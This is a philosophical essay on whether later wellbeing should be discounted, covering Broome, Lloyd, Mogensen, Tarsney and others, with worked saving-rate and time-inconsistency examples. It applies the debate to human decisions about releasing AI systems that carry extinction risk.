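This is a strong reply to anyone who discounts for one of the six reasons, but it has less force against someone who, like Lloyd, thinks lateness matters in itself. Lloyd sets aside four other defences of discounting because they use date as a stand-in for something else, such as kinship or membership of a shared community. He also denies that the comparison with distance in space undermines his view.

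To argue against Lloyd, Parfit would have to rely on impartiality or on the nuclear waste example, whose force depends on the discount rate. At 0.1 per cent a year, a billion deaths in 400 years would count for as much as 670 million today. Lloyd also thinks that, under a plausible discount, the weight given to later harms has to level off above zero, so a distant catastrophe would always count for something.

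### Broome's weighted sum

Broome sets the question out formally. He takes the wellbeing of each person's whole life, w, and adds up the value of all the lives, giving each person a weight, d:

V = d₁v(w₁) + d₂v(w₂) + … + d_I v(w_I)

Here I is the number of people who ever live, and v turns a person's wellbeing into its value, in the same way for everyone. Pure discounting means giving a lower weight d to people who live later. If all the weights are equal, any two people can swap levels of wellbeing without changing the total, which is what Broome means by impartiality.

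Utilitarians and prioritarians both give everyone a weight of 1. Utilitarians set v(w) = w, so the value of a person's wellbeing equals the wellbeing itself, while prioritarians use a v that rises more slowly as people become better off.

Suppose that Ann lives now, Ben lives a century later, and the prioritarian's v is the square root of wellbeing. A third evaluator uses the utilitarian's v but gives Ben a weight of one half because he lives later. The table shows how much a small gain for Ben counts for each evaluator, compared with the same gain for Ann.

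| View | Ann has 25, Ben has 100 | Ann has 100, Ben has 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 |
| Prioritarian | 0.5 | 2 |
| Pure discounting | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When Ben is better off, the prioritarian and the discounter both give a small gain to him half the weight of the same gain to Ann. Broome calls this discounting at the margin, and it needs no pure time preference. When Ben is worse off, the prioritarian gives his gain twice the weight of Ann's, while the discounter still gives it half. Swapping Ann's and Ben's levels changes the discounter's total but not the prioritarian's. In the table, the discounter's total is 75 in one column and 112.5 in the other, while the prioritarian's is 15 in both.

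They disagree about large losses too. When Ben has 100 and Ann has 25, reducing Ben's wellbeing to zero takes 10 from the prioritarian's total, while reducing Ann's to zero takes only 5. So the prioritarian's reason for valuing small improvements in richer people's lives less does not justify treating the ruin of those lives as a smaller loss than the ruin of ours.

The formula doesn't settle the dispute, since someone who believes in discounting can use weights that fall over time. It also takes the future population as given, so equal weights don't determine whether it would be a loss if nobody lived in 2200. Ramsey also took the population as given, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*.

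### One person, two possible dates

In 1992, the economist Tyler Cowen offered an argument against discounting that tried to avoid appealing directly to impartiality. Someone who starts life as a frozen embryo could be born now or much later. Two worlds could therefore contain the same people, each equally well off in both worlds, and differ only in when this person lives. Since neither world is better for anybody, it is natural to think them equally good. An evaluator who discounts must say that the world in which the person lives later is worse.

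Greaves gives a sharper version, in which the person, Sarah, would be slightly better off if she lived later. Suppose her life would contain 80 units of wellbeing now or 84 a century from now, and nobody else is affected. With ρ at 1 per cent, the later life is worth only 31 units today, so the evaluator prefers the earlier one, even though it is worse for Sarah and better for no one. This preference violates the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

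Broome thinks this is not a very powerful argument. Cases like Sarah's are an obscure use of the Pareto principle, and anyone already inclined to discount will probably be willing to make an exception for them. Cowen's argument assumes that the value of a world depends only on how well each person's life goes. Someone who discounts has already rejected that assumption, because she thinks the value also depends on when those lives take place. Greaves's version is harder for her to answer, because she has to defend making Sarah worse off for nobody's benefit. But she can still keep the Pareto principle for ordinary cases, in which nobody's date changes.

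### Generations that overlap

The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2012), argues in *"Future generations" are already here* that generations overlap, so discounting gives unequal weight to people who are alive at the same time. Both sides often describe it instead as a way of dividing resources between people alive now and people not yet born. At a rate of 3 per cent, with 25 years between generations, the whole lives of people aged fifty count about twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's, although all of them may be alive today. Quiggin considers this a decisive argument against any utilitarian who discounts, since utilitarians are supposed to value everyone now alive equally.

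James Shearer, a reader of Quiggin's post, disagreed with the calculation. If people live to 75, someone aged 50 has 25 years left and someone aged 25 has 50. Even at a 3 per cent discount rate, the younger person's remaining years are worth about one and a half times as much. Another reader, Watson Ladd, replied that Quiggin was counting whole lives from birth, so the number of years left doesn't matter.

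Quiggin's point does not depend on counting from birth. Suppose a medical treatment will give each person an extra year of good health at 60. Someone who is 50 now will benefit in 10 years, when the gain has a weight of 0.74, while someone who is 25 will benefit in 35 years, when it has a weight of 0.35. Both are alive today and would gain equally, but the older person's gain counts about twice as much.

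The evaluator can reply that she gives a healthy year in 2040 the same weight whoever lives it, so she treats people alive at the same time equally. On her view, the younger person's gain counts for less only because it comes later. Quiggin assumes that treating people equally means giving their whole lives equal weight, and she rejects that assumption. But he does show that she can't defend her discount rate merely by saying that people alive now may put themselves ahead of people who don't yet exist, because the same rate also puts some people alive now ahead of others.

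She could fit her view to that defence by giving full weight to everyone alive today and less to everyone born later. Quiggin says no one can draw a coherent line between current and future generations. On any given day the line is clear, since each person has either been born or not. But it moves with every birth, so today she would give a child who will be born next year less weight than she would give the same child once it is born.

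## Arguments for giving later wellbeing less weight

Besides answering critics, defenders of discounting make three arguments of their own. The first concerns how much the present generation would owe later ones if wellbeing counted equally at every date. The second comes from the mathematics of an endless future, and the third from the special concern people may have for those close to them.

### How much we would have to save

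The worry about excessive sacrifice that Parfit discussed is especially strong for saving, because the people who benefit will probably be richer than the people who save. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on assumptions that seem plausible, a ρ of zero would require us to save at least two-thirds of our income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" (quoted by Mogensen).

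The economist Partha Dasgupta (2006) agreed with Stern that people shouldn't count for less merely because they live later. But in a passage quoted by Econlib (2006), he calculated that with Stern's ρ of 0.1 per cent and η of 1, and a 4 per cent return on investment, the present generation ought to save 97.5 per cent of its output.

A simple model gives this result. Suppose that all output comes from capital, that population and technology don't change, and that society saves a constant share s of its output. A stock of capital K produces rK a year, where r is the return on investment.

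1. Saving adds srK to the capital stock each year, so capital grows at the rate sr. Output and consumption grow at the same rate, so g = sr.
2. Under the best plan, nobody could increase total wellbeing by moving a little consumption from one date to another. The return on investment must therefore equal the discount rate on goods from the Ramsey rule, which gives r = ρ + ηg.
3. Replacing g with sr gives r = ρ + ηsr, and hence s = (r − ρ)/(ηr).

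With r at 4 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| ρ | η | Share of output saved | Growth of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 48.8% | 1.95% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 32.5% | 1.3% |
| 1.5% | 1 | 62.5% | 2.5% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 31.3% | 1.25% |

If people in this economy cut their consumption from 80 per cent of output to 2.5 per cent, consumption would take about 89 years to return to its old level. Few of the adults who made the sacrifice would live to benefit from it.

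Moderate discounting doesn't help much. With η at 1, raising ρ to 1.5 per cent still leaves people saving 62.5 per cent of output. Bringing that down to 32.5 per cent requires either raising ρ to 2.7 per cent or raising η to 3 and leaving ρ at 0.1 per cent.

This is why Broome thinks the problem doesn't force anyone to discount (*Discounting Climate Change*, citing Dasgupta 2008). Giving priority to the worse off has the same effect on saving as a higher η. Suppose an extra pound adds half as much wellbeing for someone with twice the consumption, as it does when η is 1. If a prioritarian also gives that person's wellbeing a quarter of the weight, the pound counts for an eighth as much. That is the same as setting η at 3, so she would recommend saving 32.5 per cent.

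But giving strong priority to the worse off also makes heavy demands. Broome points out that prioritarians ask even more of today's rich than utilitarians do, because the rich's money would benefit today's poor. Giving this priority also does little to limit what we might have to give up to prevent extinction, because the growth term doesn't apply to the loss of whole lives.

The 97.5 per cent figure also depends on a simple model in which doubling the capital stock always doubles output. Kathryn Smith ran Stern's values through DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, and found that the best saving rate never exceeded 32 per cent. With Stern's revised value for η, it was 26 per cent. According to Greaves, assuming more technical progress also tends to lower the best rate, since later people will then be richer even if we save less for them.

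The philosopher Joseph Heath nevertheless defends a positive ρ for climate policy, partly by arguing that we would otherwise have to make unreasonable sacrifices. Tarsney replies that people face the same problem with global poverty. An American who gives modestly to charity should still prefer to prevent two cases of malaria in Ethiopia rather than one in Belize, even though Belize is closer. Like Parfit, Tarsney would set the limit on sacrifice separately, then do as much good as possible within it, wherever and whenever the benefits come. A regulator who thought it unfair to make people wait more than five years for an AI system could limit the delay to five years without giving later lives less weight.

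Tarsney also has a practical worry about economists building the limit on sacrifice into a discount rate. Their recommendation would then be the least we may decently do, but politicians would probably treat it as an ideal and adopt a weaker policy.

### If there is no last generation

Other economists discount because they can't otherwise compare futures that go on for ever. Suppose two plans affect an endless series of generations, each of which has a wellbeing of either 1 or 0:

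| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | alternating |
| Plan B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | alternating |

Plan B is better for generation 2 and worse for nobody, so it seems to be the better plan. But B is also a rearrangement of A. You can match the first well-off generation in A with the first in B, the second with the second, and so on without running out, and you can match the badly off generations the same way. If it doesn't matter which generation has which level of wellbeing, the two plans are equally good. An evaluator therefore can't treat all generations equally in this sense and also always prefer a plan that is better for someone and worse for nobody. If she discounts, she can prefer B, because generation 2's gain adds a definite amount to a finite total, but she no longer treats all generations equally.

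In this example, infinitely many generations change places. One might accept a weaker kind of equal treatment, which requires only that swapping the wellbeing levels of any two generations makes no difference. That is harder to refute, but Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no continuous ranking of endless futures can combine it with always preferring a future that is better for at least one generation and worse for none. Continuity means roughly that very small changes in everyone's wellbeing can't cause sudden jumps in the ranking. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and showed that no formula can give every endless future a number while satisfying the other two conditions.

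Greaves describes several replies. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can satisfy both conditions without continuity, so an evaluator could keep equal treatment by giving up continuity and numerical scores for futures. Christian Gollier questions whether she needs to find the best possible future, since she can often tell that a policy improves on the status quo, but that doesn't help when the totals for both are infinite.

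A more practical reply is that humanity will eventually die out, if only because the universe will stop being able to support life. With a finite number of generations, B has one more well-off generation than A, however the generations are arranged. The evaluator doesn't need to know when extinction will happen. If the chance of extinction is always at least 0.1 per cent a year, the expected length of the future is at most about 1,000 years. Expected wellbeing is then finite without any pure time preference, provided the wellbeing in any single year is limited.

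Being certain that humanity will end doesn't fully solve the mathematical problem, because its expected lifespan can still be infinite if very long futures are likely enough. Suppose humanity has a one-half chance of lasting one century, a one-quarter chance of lasting two, a one-eighth chance of lasting four, and so on. Each possibility adds half a century to the expected lifespan, so the total is infinite even though every possible future is finite.

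Even then, the problem can't justify the rates that economists use. Greaves reports Dasgupta's point that any positive ρ, however small, makes the totals finite. Her example is an annual rate of 0.00…01 per cent, with 99 zeros between the decimal point and the 1. The theorems give no reason to choose 1 per cent over a rate that small.

In 1967, Koopmans described a related paradox about saving. In the simple model above, with ρ at zero and η at 1, the formula gives a saving rate of 100 per cent. Each generation would invest everything so that a later one could enjoy more, and none would ever consume anything. Heath argues that we need to discount to avoid this outcome.

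Tarsney uses a story to show that discounting does not reliably prevent endless postponement. Someone arrives in Hell by mistake. Satan offers her a day in Heaven followed by an eternity of mild contentment in Limbo, and promises to double the value of the offer for every day she first spends in Hell. It always seems worth staying one more day, so she never leaves. If she discounts her future at 51 per cent a day, she can turn down the doubling, but if Satan tripled the value instead, staying would again seem worthwhile.

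He could also offer her one day in Heaven now, followed by an eternity in Hell. Suppose a day in Heaven is worth 100, a day in Hell −100 and a day in Limbo 1. If she discounts the future at 51 per cent a day, the eternity in Hell is worth only about −96 to her, so the whole offer is worth about 4. She accepts it, because staying in Limbo for ever is worth about 2. A high discount rate keeps people from postponing their rewards for ever, but it also makes them accept a quick reward followed by endless harm. This is a serious drawback in a rule for judging dangerous technology.

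### Favouring those close to us

Arrow also argued in 1999 that morality doesn't require us to be fully impartial. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, so perhaps we may care more about people who are close to us in time. Broome, who opposes discounting, accepts this as an effective objection to the intuition that everyone must count equally. Stern thought it was the only ethical argument for a positive ρ with "some traction". But Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, traced this kind of ethics back to David Hume and complained that Stern's review had not considered it.

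Mogensen sets out an argument for "discounting for kinship", which means giving later generations less weight because they are more distantly related to us than our children, nephews and nieces are. He counts any relationship that people recognise as family, whether or not it is biological. Time matters only because more distant relatives usually live later. Caney had objected that a person's date of birth can't lower her moral status. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower status or that everyone else should put her first. His reason comes from his relationship with her, as do reasons to favour closer kin. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative.

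Some critics think this confuses value with duty. We can consider later wellbeing just as valuable as present wellbeing without accepting that we must always do whatever produces the most wellbeing. As Greaves explains, a defender can answer that the discounted total is meant to show what we would be well advised to do, not to measure impartial value. The dispute is then about method, because the critics would count everyone equally and add a separate principle that lets people favour their own. Their approach shows how much of a recommendation comes from favouritism, which an analyst who uses a single discount rate can easily overlook.

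One of Parfit's objections to discounting for kinship was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harms. One of Mogensen's two replies is that large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries everyone alive may owe their existence to the policy. On some accounts of harm, the policy therefore can't have harmed them if their lives are worth living. Mogensen concludes only that it is hard to base an objection on harm, not that their suffering is unimportant.

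His other reply is that relationships clearly matter to the ethics of harm. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but they would feel a much stronger reason against it if the one were their own child. This shows only that parents have an extra reason not to harm their own children. Parfit's opponent needs to show that parents' reason not to harm a stranger is weaker than anyone else's.

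Parfit also objected that a discount for kinship has to level off, so its rate must fall with distance. Mogensen accepts this but denies that societies have to be time consistent. Two people can hold opposite beliefs without either being irrational. Successive generations are also different people, with different families and loyalties, so he sees no reason why their priorities should agree. Broome thinks a government that plans this way is incoherent.

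Mogensen also limits how steeply we may discount, because he thinks our remote descendants shouldn't count for less than strangers. At 1.5 per cent a year, the wellbeing of a person living in 500 years counts 1/1,710 as much as ours. Accepting that would mean valuing one of us above 1,710 strangers alive today, which he considers excessive. He suggests that, apart from allowing for the chance of extinction, the weight should never fall below 1/500. A rate of 1.5 per cent a year would reach that limit after about 417 years.

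Even with a floor like that, a large enough future can outweigh the present. Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that, averaged over the possibilities, at least 100,000 people will live in the future for each person alive now. If each of them counted for 1/500 as much as a person alive now, together they would count for at least 200 times as much as everyone alive today. Mogensen admits that his view therefore doesn't protect the present generation from very great sacrifices.

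Discounting for kinship also seems to apply only within families. Many people in rich countries are strangers both to the people in poor countries who would benefit from aid today and to those who would benefit from climate policy in a century, so kinship is no reason for them to favour either group. Kinship also doesn't give a single discount rate for everyone, because different people have different descendants.

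Mogensen answers by considering what all the people now alive have reason to do together. Suppose two mothers can save two of three drowning people, but only if they work together. One is the first mother's son, one is the second mother's daughter, and the third is a stranger to both. Neither mother has any reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, present humanity as a whole may have reason to put the next generation first, because all its members are our children.

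Mogensen applies this idea to problems that need international coordination, including risks from AI. But he leaves open whether the "world community" consists of people or of states, and whether reasons it has as a group also apply to its members. A single company deciding whether to release a system isn't acting for all of humanity, so it can't assume that humanity's reasons apply to it. Mogensen also thinks most kinship discounting is optional. People must favour their close relatives to some extent and may favour them much more, so a generation that discounted very little would seldom be doing anything wrong.

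According to Tarsney, Heath also defends discounting by appealing to how institutions divide responsibility. We give governments more responsibility for their own territory without thinking that people elsewhere matter less, partly because officials know more about local needs and can meet them more cheaply. Each generation might likewise take responsibility mainly for itself and the next one or two. Tarsney replies that analysts already account for uncertainty and cost, so using them to justify a discount rate as well would count them twice. These considerations can even favour the distant future. For example, strict climate policies would probably do little within 50 years, but even modest ones are likely to prevent a great deal of harm within 150.

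### Nearness in time as a relationship

Lloyd calls his view that nearness in time by itself strengthens some duties Robust Temporalism. He explains why time should matter by considering which events a person can still influence. In his example, the woman in the bunker and the people who will be in danger in five days can still affect almost all the same future events. By the time the second town is in danger, seventy years from now, many of those events will have already happened, so the people living there will be unable to affect them. Lloyd suggests that people who share responsibility for the same stretch of the future have a relationship that can create special duties, somewhat as friendship does.

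He admits that he doesn't yet know how to define the degree of overlap, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. He also accepts the odd consequence that his argument gives no reason to prioritize an animal suffering today over one suffering in seventy years, since animals can't have moral responsibilities and so can't share any with us.

Lloyd agrees with Parfit that the weight of later people must level off above zero, and he compares the resulting changes of plan to the change in a man's duties when he remarries. But he would let the weight fall further than Mogensen would. He uses estimates that a malaria charity saves a life for about $3,500, while work against extinction from biotechnology may cost as little as $0.10 per year of life, or $7 for a life of seventy years. A donor with $3,500 can therefore save one person soon or add 500 expected lives, nearly all of them in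 the distant future. She should choose the malaria charity if distant lives have a weight clearly below 1/500, and Lloyd finds a weight that low reasonably plausible.

Both philosophers are relying on intuition here, and the cost estimates matter at least as much as the difference between their intuitions. The same source estimates that the biotechnology work costs up to $100 per year of life. At $100, spending $3,500 on it adds only half an expected life, so the malaria charity is the better choice even without discounting.

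### Imposing a risk of extinction

Most of these arguments concern how much we must do for later people. Favouritism is much easier to defend when it means declining to help than when it means doing harm. A father may buy his daughter a present with money that could have saved a stranger's child, but he may not poison that child to get her the present. Holding back an AI system fails to provide its benefits, whereas deploying it may expose everyone to a risk of death.

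Tarsney applies the same distinction to relations between countries. A country may have no duty to send famine relief abroad, but it certainly has a duty not to cause a famine there for the sake of its own economy. He thinks the duty not to cause disasters doesn't weaken with distance in space or time.

Lloyd is less sure, because friendship seems to strengthen both the duty to help and the duty not to harm, and nearness in time may do the same. Some of the people he has asked even think that the duty not to kill weakens faster over time than the duty to save. Suppose killing one stranger today is permissible only if it saves at least five others today. These people might allow killing one to save four if all the deaths would happen fifty years from now. Lloyd leaves open whether they are right.

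Much of this dispute would not matter if an AI system caused extinction soon after its release. Everyone then alive would die, including our children and grandchildren, and kinship and nearness in time give these people the most weight. With eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Nearly all of those at risk are strangers to the developers, who have no more right than anyone else to endanger them.

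Partiality could still reduce the weight given to people who would never be born if humanity died out. The duty not to harm doesn't clearly protect them, because they would never exist. An evaluator who regards their absence as a loss could give it less weight because they are distant from us, though on Mogensen's and Lloyd's views that weight has a lower limit. This might greatly weaken the case for caution if that case depends mostly on the size of the future, but it wouldn't reduce the weight of the 80 million expected deaths.

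If the system would instead cause a catastrophe only after two centuries, the victims would be real people, but many of them might never have existed if the developers had held the system back. Mogensen's first reply to Parfit would make it hard to say that the developers had harmed those people. Lloyd could say that the developers had a weaker duty to them than to people alive today, while for Tarsney the duty would be just as strong.

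## Broome's argument that discounting makes policy incoherent

Mogensen and Lloyd both defend discounting by appealing to relationships. Broome takes this defence seriously, but he argues that a government can't rely on it and still plan coherently. The date from which a discounter judges is central to his argument.

Suppose a discounter gives wellbeing in 2126 less weight than wellbeing in 2026. She may think it counts for less because it comes later in history. People in 2126 should then agree with her, and a single ranking of outcomes holds at every date. Broome calls this kind of theory neutral. Or she may think it counts for less because it is far in her own future. People in 2126 will then have a different ranking, in which their own wellbeing has full weight. Broome calls this view temporal relativity. He thinks both views create problems for the discounter.

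### One ranking for every date

If earlier wellbeing always counts for more, then people in the past count for more than anyone alive today, and the further back they lived, the more they count. Broome doubts that anyone would accept this. People who want to favour those near to them in time would give the distant past less weight than the present.

This could affect policy even though we can do little for the dead. Broome (1992), in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*, gives the example of Shakespeare, who seems to have believed that lasting fame is a great benefit to an author. If he was right, we can still benefit him by spreading his fame. He died 410 years ago, so with ρ at 1 per cent, a benefit to him would count about 60 times as much as the same benefit to someone alive now, and at 3 per cent about 220,000 times as much. At Stern's 0.1 per cent it would count only 1.5 times as much,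 so the example has little force against very low rates.

The same problem arises among people alive today. If the weight given to people's wellbeing depends on when they were born, then at a discount rate of 3 per cent a thirty-year-old has to count a seventy-year-old's wellbeing more than three times as much as her own. Broome thinks it is demanding a lot of anyone to value another person's wellbeing above her own.

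A neutral discounter is at least consistent over time, because she attaches her weights to calendar dates. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing when they would live. He argued that they would reject time preference because it would lead people at different dates to weigh one another's claims differently. Broome replied that a constant discount rate throughout history would avoid this disagreement, since every generation could agree that each one counts for slightly less than the one before. He thought Rawls's choosers might even agree to act on such a rule, at least if history had no first or last generation. Each generation would do worse relative to its predecessors but better relative to its successors, and the rule would require less self-control than equal treatment. But he meant this only as a rule for action, and found it implausible as an account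 of what is good.

### A different ranking at each date

Supporters of discounting therefore usually accept temporal relativity. Arrow, for example, gives future lives less weight than present ones, but he doesn't give present lives less weight than past ones. This is a problem for a government because it exists at many dates and so has to use many rankings in turn.

Broome imagines a government making plans in 2020. It gives people alive at the time more weight than people not yet born, and on that basis it rightly judges that a certain policy is best. If it ought to do what is best, it ought to adopt the policy. By 2023 some people have died and others have been born. On the relativist view the dead now count for less and the newborn for more, so the policy may no longer be best, and the government may rightly conclude that it should not have adopted it. This may have been predictable in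 2020, in which case the government was right to adopt a policy that it knew it would be right to condemn three years later. Broome says that such policy making is "not consistent with rational agency".

Broome doesn't think the objection applies to parents who favour their own children. Two parents have different rankings, but each only has to act on her own. The government in his example has to act on the 2020 ranking and then on the 2023 one.

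Broome had been more cautious about a similar point in 1992. He knew from Strotz that a government with a changing discount rate might change its mind as time passed, and he suspected something was wrong with that. But he wasn't sure the suspicion could become a proper argument for a constant rate.

### Reversed choices and changed verdicts

In Broome's example, the government changes its verdict on a policy it has already adopted. This differs from changing its mind about something it has not yet done, as two invented cases show.

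Suppose a regulator gives living people a weight of 1 and people not yet born a weight of 0.5. In ten years she will have to decide whether to hold back an AI system. Holding it back would reduce the wellbeing of people alive today by 10 units and increase the wellbeing of people born during those ten years by 16 units. Today she counts the benefit as 8, for a total of −2, so she plans to release the system. When the decision is due, everyone affected is alive, so she counts the benefit as 16, for a total of +6. She then reverses her plan and holds the system back, although she has learned nothing new.

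If the births and benefits are spread evenly over the ten years, she will change her mind after only two and a half. Like the hyperbolic discounter, she can lose by acting on both rankings. Today she would give up to 2 units to rule out holding the system back, and in ten years she would give up to 6 to restore the option. She could avoid the reversal by keeping today's date as the cutoff for births, but in 2036 she would then have to count a nine-year-old's wellbeing half as much as an eleven-year-old's.

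Suppose instead that her weights fall by 3 per cent a year in both directions from the present, so that wellbeing twenty years ago and wellbeing twenty years from now both have a weight of 0.55. A policy will bring a gain of 100 now and a cost of 150 in twenty years. Today the cost counts as 82, so she adopts the policy. Twenty years later, the gain counts as 55 and the cost as 150, so she condemns it. Her judgement changes after a little over three years, while the cost is still in the future.

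Yet she never reverses a choice that is still open to her. Suppose that in year 10 she will be able to prevent the cost by giving something up. Today she thinks it would be worth giving up as much as 111 units then, and in year 10 she will think the same. Her discount rate between any two future dates is constant, which is all Strotz's result requires.

To keep approving of the policy, she would have to give the past more weight than the present. A neutral discounter looking back from year 20 would count the original gain as 182, more than the cost of 150. Someone who counted everyone equally would also give the same verdict at any date. She would hold back the AI system in the earlier case, where the total is +6, and reject the policy in this one, where the total is −50.

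| How the evaluator sets her weights | Can she reverse a choice still open to her? | Can she come to condemn a policy she rightly adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight at every date | no | no |
| Constant rate through all of history, so the past counts for most | no | no |
| Constant rate in both directions from the present | no | yes |
| Constant rate for the future, with past and present equal | no | yes |
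| Full weight for the living, less for the unborn | yes | yes |
| Rate that falls with distance from the present | yes | yes |

Broome's objection therefore covers more kinds of discounting than Strotz's result does. An economist who discounts the future at a constant rate ρ avoids the inconsistency Strotz identified, but she still has to say how much the past counts. Unless it counts for more than the present, she will sometimes later condemn policies that she was right to adopt.

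### Is it harmless to condemn the past?

A discounter can reply that this doesn't matter. The past is the same whichever option she picks next, so the weight she gives it doesn't affect her choice. Her regret can't undo the policy, and nobody can profit from it by selling her one plan and then another. If Broome's objection is only about this kind of regret, she may feel free to ignore it.

Broome could answer by asking what she would do if the same policy came up again. In year 20 she condemns the original decision, because she now values the past gain at only 55, which doesn't justify a present cost of 150. She is then offered another gain of 100 in return for a cost of 150 twenty years later. She accepts, because she values that future cost at only 82. She thinks she was wrong to adopt the policy the first time and right to adopt it again, although the two decisions differ only in their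 dates. No one can make money from her, but it is hard to see what lesson her successors should draw from her experience.

She can insist that she should make each decision by the ranking that holds at the time. This position is coherent, and Broome's example alone doesn't refute it. But if she holds it, she can't learn from her verdicts on the past, and she will struggle to defend her policy to the people who later bear its burdens.

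Verdicts on the past can also change what people do. In *Backward Discounting*, Ray, Vellodi and Wang (2017) imagine that you hire someone to manage your business affairs and write them a letter of recommendation at the end. If recent results impress you more than early ones, the manager has a reason to delay some of your income until shortly before you write. A regulator who expects the public to judge her in twenty years has a similar reason to reject the policy with the gain of 100, even though she ranks it best today.

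Fear of later blame is a poor safeguard against extinction, though. If an AI system kills everyone, no government will be left to condemn the decision to deploy it, so an official who is cautious only to protect her reputation has less to fear from extinction than from a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Broome's objection doesn't depend on there being survivors, since a relativist theory has a ranking for each date, whether or not anyone is alive to use it.

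### Taking later regret into account

Some economists think that regret about the past should affect today's choices. In *The Social Discount Rate*, Caplin and Leahy (2004) apply this idea to the use of market interest rates for public investment. They argue that market rates respect people's preferences only if their preferences about all choices, including past ones, stay the same over time, and that this holds only under stringent conditions. People may come to regret how much they spent when they were younger. The paper's abstract on Caplin's website calls this "retrospective time inconsistency".

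Someone who spends heavily at thirty affects interest rates. At sixty she may wish she had saved more, but she can't trade with her younger self, so her regret has no effect on the rates when she was thirty. If you treat a person at different ages as several people with different interests, market rates reflect only the interests of the one choosing at the time. Caplin and Leahy conclude that under more reasonable conditions policymakers should be more patient than private citizens.

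The policy with a gain of 100 and a cost of 150 is worth about 18 when judged from today, but about −95 when judged from year 20. A planner who gave the later judgment only 16 per cent of the weight, and today's judgment the rest, would be close to rejecting the policy. With equal weights, she would compare a gain of 77 with a cost of 116.

Taking later regret into account has a price, however. Ray and colleagues model a person who discounts both the past and the future at constant rates, but who also cares how her life will look to her at some later age, such as retirement. Let t be her present age, T her retirement age and s an age between the two. If she gives her present self a weight of α and her retired self a weight of β, and ρ is the same in both directions, wellbeing at s has the weight

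αe^(−ρ(s − t)) + βe^(−ρ(T − s))

The first term falls as s gets later, because s is farther from her present self. The second term rises, because s is closer to her retirement. Their sum doesn't fall at a constant rate, so her plans can change.

Suppose a thirty-year-old expects to look back at seventy, with ρ at 2 per cent, α at 0.7 and β at 0.3. She discounts by about 1.3 per cent between this year and next, but by only 0.8 per cent between the ages of fifty and fifty-one. When she reaches fifty, she will discount by 1.1 per cent over that same year. If waiting from fifty to fifty-one would make some gain 1 per cent larger, she plans at thirty to wait, but at fifty she takes the smaller gain at once. Ray and colleagues think this may explain the impatience about immediate choices that other economists attribute to hyperbolic discounting.

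This result is awkward for a discounter who called her regret harmless. If she ignores the regret, she never reverses a choice that is still open, but she disregards a judgment that she believes will be correct when she makes it. If she gives that judgment some weight, she is likely to start reversing her choices. In the model, she stays consistent if she gives all the weight to the single later age T. But judged from T, wellbeing counts for more the closer it is to T, so a government that evaluated every policy from the standpoint of 2100 would favour people living in 2090 over people living now, which is the opposite of what discounters want.

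The evidence that people discount the past concerns their own experiences and payoffs. Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate report that people value past and future outcomes less the further away they are. People usually prefer a future outcome to an equally distant past one, though the preference reversed when the payoffs were small and the distances long, so the equal rates in the example are a simplification. Ray, Vellodi and Wang (2024) treat the memory of past consumption as part of what a person experiences now in *Past and Future*, the published version of their model. In their model, an old pleasure that has faded matters less partly because it contributes less to her present wellbeing. None of this shows that the people who enjoyed a benefit twenty years ago mattered less than people do today.

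### Lloyd's defence of changing duties

Lloyd wants the weight of later people to level off above zero, so he has to accept reversed choices, which he argues can be reasonable. Suppose the weight starts at 1 and approaches 0.2, with the part above 0.2 shrinking by 3 per cent a year. Someone can prevent either 100 deaths in thirty years or 150 deaths in fifty. Today the 100 deaths count as 53 and the 150 as 57, so she should plan to prevent the 150. After thirty years, the 100 deaths count as 100 and the 150 as 96, so she should switch. On Lloyd's view, she has a moral reason today to stop herself from switching later, and a moral reason to switch when the time comes. He admits this sounds odd, especially because her reason to bind herself is strongest if she knows she will be highly motivated to do her duty.

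Lloyd tries to make it less odd with a story about a morally perfect man who wants to set up a charitable foundation with inherited money. His wife has devoted her life to the archaeology of ancient Mesopotamia, so he decides to fund a museum of her discoveries. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. Once he remarries, he will have a strong reason to spend the money on cancer research. Lloyd thinks the man may still have a reason today to write a charter that commits the foundation to the museum forever. A promise to his present wife might be enough, since it would give him a new duty later. He may also have reasons to keep some freedom to meet his future obligations, so the best plan might be to reserve only part of the money for the museum.

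The story challenges the exception Broome makes for parents. Broome says that a parent has a single point of view, but the husband's point of view changes when he remarries, and he knows in advance that it will. A parent who plans to have a second child is in a similar position. If their changing priorities are rational, a foreseen change in priorities isn't enough to show that an agent is irrational.

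Broome could answer that the husband's duties change because he enters a new marriage, whereas in the case of the 100 and 150 deaths nothing happens except that thirty years pass. Lloyd would say that the relationship changes there too, because the people in danger have come to share more of the future with the person who can save them. The main dispute is whether this change is enough like a marriage. Broome could also say that people expect a husband to favour his wife, but expect a government to serve a whole population that includes newcomers every year. A minister's own attachments would not be enough to justify locking up public money today to stop her successors from doing their duty.

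Broome's conclusion about what the government ought to do depends on his assumption that it ought to adopt the best policy. Lloyd can reject that assumption because his claim is about duties, not about which outcomes are best. His view therefore avoids the objection that it makes what is best change with the date. But a government that followed his view would still abandon its own plans and spend resources on commitments that it later wanted to break.

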